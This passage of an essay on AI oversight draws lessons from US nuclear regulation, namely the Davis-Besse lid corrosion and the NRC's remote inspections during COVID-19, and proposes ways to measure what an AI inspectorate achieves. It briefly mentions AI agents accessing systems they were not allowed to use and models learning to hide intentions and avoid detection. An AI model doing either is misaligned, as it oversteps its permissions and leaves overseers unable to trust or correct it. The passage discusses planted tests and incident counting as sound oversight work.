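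The owner of the Davis-Besse plant had tolerated leaks for years and tended to treat the symptoms to avoid interrupting production. In 2001, after inspections at another plant had found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to check their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait until Davis-Besse refueled in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

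The senior resident inspector had learned of acid deposits on the lid in spring 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel, but he did not tell his supervisor or look into it further. A 2004 GAO report includes a photograph of rust and acid on the lid that plant staff had shown to the resident inspector. The NRC's regional office was short of staff at the time and was concentrating on plants it considered more troubled.

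The NRC therefore already had access, which is the main subject of most proposals for AI inspection. It had someone in the building who knew about the deposits almost two years before the discovery. It still needed that person to understand what the deposits might mean, and a routine for reporting them to someone who understood. The task force made 51 recommendations, including better training and inspection guidance, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

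### Remote inspection during COVID-19

During the pandemic, the NRC had an unplanned trial of inspecting with fewer people on site. In April 2020 it told resident inspectors to visit their plants only once every three days, and it postponed on-site inspections by regional staff (Franke 2022, *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned, Best Practices*). Inspectors followed events from home through the plants' databases and video calls. The agency returned fully to its normal program only in May 2023, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Resident Inspectors*.

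NRC inspectors completed most of their work during the pandemic. The *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), from the NRC Office of the Inspector General, found that they spent about as many hours on inspection in 2020 as in 2018. But at 19 plants they could not complete at least one inspection procedure. Many of the unfinished procedures involved refueling, because inspectors cannot observe that work after it is done. Davis-Besse was one of the plants where the refueling inspection was not completed.

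Reading documents from home worked well, though some team inspections ran past their planned end dates. People inside and outside the NRC broadly agreed that most inspections were still most effective on site, and Franke's group expected that inspectors could rarely do an entire inspection remotely. A foreign regulator told the group that its own remote inspections had probably succeeded because the inspectors already knew the plants and their staff. A new AI inspectorate would not have that advantage, so starting with remote access alone would be unwise.

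The trial did not establish whether the plants became less safe. Industry representatives told the NRC that the number of violations was in line with past performance, but inspectors who visit less often may miss more violations, so violations could increase without the count rising. There was no comparison group because every plant changed at the same time, and the plants also changed how they worked to protect their staff. Damage of the kind found at Davis-Besse can take years to discover.

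The NRC could have learned a little more. Franke's group wanted the agency to keep looking for harmful trends that the pandemic might have caused. According to the NRC's *Plan and Timeline for Implementing Recommendations from the Follow-On Review of Lessons-Learned*, staff rejected a proposal to have resident inspectors prioritize such checks because they judged it an ineffective use of the inspectors' time. The inspector general had already called the effects of the changes unclear.

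### Testing inspection in AI

An AI inspectorate could measure its effect on small, frequent problems, such as agents that access systems they are not allowed to use. To detect a 9% drop, the size found in the workplace studies, it would need about 1,850 incidents in an uninspected group and nearly as many in an inspected one. If inspections halved the number of incidents, about 50 in the uninspected group would be enough. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a 5% significance level, and independent incidents. The last assumption is doubtful in AI, where one flaw can affect thousands of agents at once.

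There are too few frontier developers for a trial that inspects half of them and leaves the rest alone, and such a trial would be reckless. The inspectorate could instead randomize within companies, drawing lots to decide which teams or monitoring systems to examine first and comparing them with those still waiting. But staff would talk to one another, so some of the improvement would spread to the comparison teams and make the inspections look less useful than they were.

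Comparing AI companies that invite evaluators with those that don't would be much less reliable, because companies that welcome METR or Apollo may have been more careful from the start. Levine made a similar point about an OSHA program that recognizes workplaces with good safety practices. Its members have low injury rates, but they need low rates to join.

The number of incidents that a developer reports is a poor measure on its own, because good inspection should make the developer find and report more of them. A better measure would be the share of incidents that outsiders discover first. A hacked company has its own reasons to report an incident, just as an injured worker does when claiming compensation. If that share fell, the developer would probably be getting better at catching its own problems. But outsiders rarely see incidents that stay inside the company, so inspectors would have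 to search for those themselves.

Two separate searches would also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer records 60 incidents in a quarter. Inspectors search the same logs without seeing the developer's list and find 40, of which 30 are on it. The inspectors found half of the developer's 60, so if they were equally good at finding the rest, their 40 are half of the total. The total would then be about 80. The two searches found 70 between them, so both missed about ten. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because incidents that are easy for one side to find tend to be easy for the other.

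The inspectorate could also separately measure how long a developer takes to discover an incident and how long it then takes to report it. Legal deadlines mostly shorten the time to report. The time to discovery is a better sign of whether anyone is monitoring for incidents. However, a developer that searched its old logs and found a year-old incident would raise its average discovery time, even though inspectors would want it to make such searches, so the inspectorate should count these discoveries separately.

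Fewer small incidents would not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe, because an agent deleting the wrong files may have quite different causes from a model deliberately hiding its intentions. Training models against every detected misbehavior could even reduce the first problem while making the second worse, if the models learned to avoid detection. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's models were improving. That finding was valuable, but it is one case, and nobody knows what harm it prevented.

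For rare dangers, an inspectorate would probably learn most from planted tests. It could have a model attempt something forbidden in a harmless setting, without telling the staff who monitor it, and record whether anyone noticed, how long it took and whether the warning reached someone who could stop the model. It could test its own inspectors in the same way. At Davis-Besse, a planted acid deposit might have revealed that an inspector could see one and tell nobody, though it would not have shown how fast steel corrodes.
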